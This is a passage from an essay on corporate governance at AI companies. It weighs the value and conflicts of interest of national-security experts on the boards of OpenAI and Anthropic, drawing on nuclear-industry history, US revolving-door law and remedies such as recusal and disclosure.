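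Good judgement about rare disasters is also hard to see in a company's record. Suppose a director's questions cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Over ten years, the chance of no disaster rises from about 82 percent to about 90 percent. That is a valuable improvement, but most companies would have a clean record either way.

Companies don't appoint experts at random, which makes the problem worse. *Countering Political Risk With Board Appointments* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that when a company's political risk rises by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies), it becomes 7.7 percent more likely to appoint a politically connected director. When other kinds of risk increase, the proportion of such directors falls. Companies seem to want these directors for dealing with politics and to look elsewhere for help with other risks.

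An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can mislead. Of 200 companies, 100 have weak security and a 20 percent chance of a serious breach each year, and the other 100 have good security and a 5 percent chance. A cybersecurity expert on the board reduces either risk by a quarter. The companies with weak security are more worried, so 60 of them appoint an expert, compared with 20 of those with good security.

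| | Companies | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an expert | 60 weak, 20 good | 9.75 | 12.2% |
| Without one | 40 weak, 80 good | 12 | 10% |

The experts prevent a quarter of the breaches at every company they join, yet companies with experts have more breaches than companies without them.

Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that companies with a board committee on technology were more likely to report a security breach, though the association was weaker for older committees. Companies may set up these committees when they are already in trouble, or new committees may find intrusions that nobody had been looking for. Research on directors with cybersecurity careers is also limited by poor data. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring companies to disclose which directors have such expertise, but it dropped the requirement from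 its final rule in 2023. Diplomats are even harder to study because researchers usually group them with former senators and other officials.

### What naval officers brought to nuclear power

American nuclear power offers a better test, because retired officers there worked on safety itself. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants. They chose Eugene Wilkinson as its first president. He was a retired vice admiral who had been the original commander of Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. Zack Pate, another veteran of the naval nuclear programme, succeeded him.

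Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the navy's programme, expected operators to understand the physics behind a procedure as well as follow it. Experienced inspectors came aboard to watch crews handle drills, and the navy shared lessons from a fault on one ship with the others. INPO adapted these practices to power stations. Its teams, which included engineers on loan from other companies, watched operators at work and graded each plant. It also circulated reports of faults and mistakes, so that a plant in Georgia could fix a pump before it failed the way one had in Ohio.

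Rickover could remove an officer, but INPO had no such power over a company. It relied heavily on embarrassing chief executives, who met in private and learned how each other's plants had done. This didn't always work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, private pressure became effective only after the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of senior management to the owner's directors, and the company's leaders left.

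The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and nobody can separate the two effects cleanly.

Wilkinson had run naval reactors, which are closely related to the most common type of civilian reactor. The armed forces don't train frontier models, so a retired officer who joins OpenAI or Anthropic knows a lot about attackers and disciplined operations but has never been responsible for such a model. The nearest equivalent to Wilkinson would be someone who had spent years supervising large training runs, and nearly everyone with that experience works for the AI companies.

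The industries also differ in how much their members depend on one another. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Most electricity companies then served separate areas, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and try to hide their methods. An accident at one might hurt them all, but it might also send that developer's customers to a rival. No American regulator has a general power to shut down a frontier developer, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down Peach Bottom.

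Reactors also stay much the same for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn how they fail. A new AI model may fail in ways that its predecessor did not. Sharing accident reports and letting experienced outsiders watch the work should still carry over to AI, since neither practice depends on the details of the machine. A fixed list of safe procedures would go out of date much sooner.

### Four concerns about loyalty

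Even an expert with excellent judgement may use it to serve someone other than the public. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, raised this objection the day after OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment. He called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director on its board*). Snowden saw only one reason to put a former NSA director on a board. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and work, and an intelligence agency could learn a great deal from those conversations.

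OpenAI said it appointed Nakasone to help with cyber-defence, which was also part of his old job. Snowden offered no evidence of a plan to share data. The best argument against his claim comes from his own leaks, which showed that the NSA was already obtaining data from American internet companies under legal orders, without needing an ally on their boards. A director would also find it hard to divert customers' conversations without the help of many employees.

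But a director can influence a company without doing anything secret. The NSA bought some records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial sellers without a warrant, and Nakasone confirmed the purchases in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden shortly before retiring from the agency. If an agency asked OpenAI for data that the company could legally either share or withhold, a director who had considered such purchases normal might see less reason to refuse. Customers have little means of checking, because US law generally lets companies publish the number of national-security requests they receive only in broad ranges.

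A former official may also be thinking about the next job. Luechinger and Moser cite Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement official who gave Boeing an inflated contract price and confidential information about a competitor in return for a job. At an AI company, someone who wants a government job can instead have a reason to favor the government. An Anthropic trustee who hoped for a post in the Trump administration, for example, would have had a personal reason to advise Dario Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026.

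Many of these experts have already held the most important jobs they are likely to hold, so the temptation may be small. Ambitious experts don't always have reason to side with the present government either. Someone who hoped to serve the next Democratic president could have gained by urging Amodei to resist. The public can't see what a trustee hopes for, so it is reasonable to ask her for a promise about future jobs, whatever her character.

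National loyalty is harder to avoid. OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity and Anthropic's to humanity's long-term benefit, but a former American official has spent a career putting American interests first. When an AI agent breaks into an Australian government portal, an American director may consider how the US government will react before he considers what the Australian government needs to know. He need not have any bad intention, since the people he knows, and who will call him, are in Washington.

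American law governs these companies, and the US government can do more to them than any other government can, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 showed. They need people who understand that government. Experienced diplomats have also spent years explaining other countries' fears to their own superiors, which makes some of them better than most engineers at seeing a foreign point of view. That skill is a good reason to appoint diplomats, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them should come from one country.

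The last concern is that national-security experts may bring old habits of thought to AI. Someone who has spent 30 years watching a rival's missiles may see a rival's AI models the same way, and treat a shared danger as a contest that one side must win. If all the advisers think this way, the directors may never hear that a faster race could leave their own country less safe.

Security specialists are not as uniform as this suggests. James Fearon, Karl Mueller and Jim Mitre all study war, and all three doubt that AI will cause one. Arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union also depended on officials who had spent their careers preparing to fight it. Benmelech and Frydman's results are a small further reason for doubt, since the veterans in their sample ran their companies more cautiously than other executives. But that finding concerns factories and budgets, and it was weakest among those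 who had served longest. The habit of treating things as threats probably varies more between individuals than between professions. An appointing body could learn a lot by asking candidates when they last argued against treating something as a threat.

### Richard Fontaine's two roles

Fontaine's two roles at Anthropic give him a conflict of interest, whatever his character. As a trustee he helps oversee the company, and as a member of its advisory council he helps it find national-security uses for its models. Suppose the council recommends a tool that helps an allied intelligence service decide whom to watch, and the service later uses it against journalists. The five trustees would have to judge whether the directors had been careless in approving the tool, and Fontaine, one of the five, would have helped propose it.

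Trustees have few rights to information, so it helps to have one on the council. A trustee who hears what the company is offering to intelligence agencies can spot a problem before it becomes a scandal. But he could get most of this benefit if he had the right to attend council meetings as an observer, without helping to write the recommendations. The council had ten other members when Anthropic announced it, so it would lose little if he left.

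Fontaine's main job may also create a conflict of interest. He leads CNAS, which publishes work on AI policy, including subjects such as chip controls on which Anthropic has a strong position. Fontaine has stayed on the Trust, but Jason Matheny, who faced much the same difficulty as head of RAND, left to avoid it.

CNAS accepts money from AI companies. Its annual donor lists have included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which have invested in Anthropic. CNAS has also received grants for its AI work from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The announcement of Fontaine's appointment did not address whether Anthropic itself has given money to CNAS.

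CNAS says in its reports that it has sole editorial control over its research and takes no institutional position on policy. Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, so it isn't obvious which way their money would influence Fontaine. As CNAS's chief executive, however, he has to raise its budget every year. Though he has no stake in Anthropic as a trustee, his employer can still depend on companies that do. A donor list shows who gave and roughly how much, but usually not what a donor hoped to get or whether Fontaine takes part in the Trust's decisions when a donor has an interest in the result.

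### What the law forbids former officials to do

US law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer, mainly by limiting their contact with the government. Most of the rules are in section 207 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Congress added a stricter rule for generals and admirals in 2017, and a separate law covers people who handled large contracts.

| Former official | What the person may not do | For how long |
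|---|---|---|
| Anyone from the executive branch | Try to influence the government for someone else on a specific matter, such as a contract, that he or she worked on personally and substantially | Permanently |
| Anyone from the executive branch | Do the same on a specific matter that fell under his or her responsibility in the last year of service | Two years |
| Senior officials | Contact their old department to seek official action for someone else | One year |
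| Cabinet members and others at the top | Contact their old department, or top officials elsewhere in the executive branch, for the same purpose | Two years |
| Three- and four-star generals and admirals | Lobby the Defense Department | Two years |
| Officials with certain key roles in a contract above $10 million | Accept pay from the contractor | One year |

Nakasone, a four-star general, retired in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board four months later. The law allowed this but barred him from lobbying the Defense Department until early 2026. OpenAI won a $200 million contract from the department in June 2025, while the ban was in force. He could still sit on the board that oversaw the work, and there is no public sign that he broke the ban.

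These laws protect the government from its former employees. They make it harder for a general to win a contract from his former subordinates, but they don't address Snowden's worry, because no waiting period applies to a director who favours his old agency inside the company. They hardly affect Fontaine's position either, because the Defense Policy Board, on which he sat until 2025, mostly gives general advice, which rarely counts as a specific matter. They also don't prevent him from being both a trustee and a council member.

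### Recusal, disclosure, waiting periods and a wider mix of people

Since the law leaves these gaps, a company has to fill them with its own rules. The most common remedy is recusal, in which a person with a conflict stays out of the decision, as Paul Christiano has promised to do at the government's AI center. Recusal works well when the conflict is narrow and other people have the same knowledge, but badly when the person is the only expert. If Fontaine withdrew whenever the Trust discussed intelligence contracts, a full Trust would lose the trustee who knows the subject best, and the remaining four could split evenly. Anthropic would do better to remove the conflict by ending one of his roles.

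Disclosing an expert's interests lets her keep advising and lets others judge the advice. Janssen mentions encouraging evidence from Germany, where a 2007 law made members of parliament reveal their outside incomes. Companies with connections to them had outperformed others in 2006, and this advantage disappeared when the connections became public. Comparing one year on either side of the law doesn't prove much, since many other things changed in 2007. At an AI company, a useful disclosure would cover an expert's other posts, pay, large donors to her main employer and any talks about a government job. It would also list the decisions she stayed out of. Few companies publish that list, though it is the item that shows whether the policy has any effect.

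Waiting periods help most with promises of future jobs. If nobody could join a company within two years of regulating it or buying from it, a serving official would have less reason to please it. Trustees might likewise agree not to take a paid post at the company for two years after leaving the Trust, which would have stopped Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from moving straight into Anthropic's management. But an expert's knowledge becomes outdated during the wait, and long waits favour people who can afford to go without a salary.

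A wider mix of nationalities would most directly address the concern about a single country's view, but research on other companies suggests that it helps only under certain conditions. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2012) found that large American companies with foreign independent directors made better acquisitions in those directors' home regions. However, these directors missed more board meetings, and their companies performed worse overall. Selection may explain some of this too, and video calls have since made attendance easier. The findings still suggest choosing a foreign expert from a region where the company faces real decisions and making sure that she can do the work.

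Security rules also make it harder to use foreign experts. A former Australian or Indian diplomat could advise on how Anthropic's conduct looks from abroad, but usually couldn't see American classified information. If she became a trustee, an agency might also treat her as a source of foreign influence. Anthropic could avoid most of that problem by giving her a seat on the advisory council instead, and could also give the trustees a few foreign advisers of their own.

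Mixing professions is easier, and it limits the influence of any one set of loyalties as well as improving judgement. A former intelligence officer and a human-rights lawyer would ask different questions about a contract with a foreign police force, and they would have different former colleagues to please. It also matters that someone else can tell when the expert is wrong. An arms-control negotiator who has dealt with a country, for example, can challenge a retired general's claims about what its spies can do.
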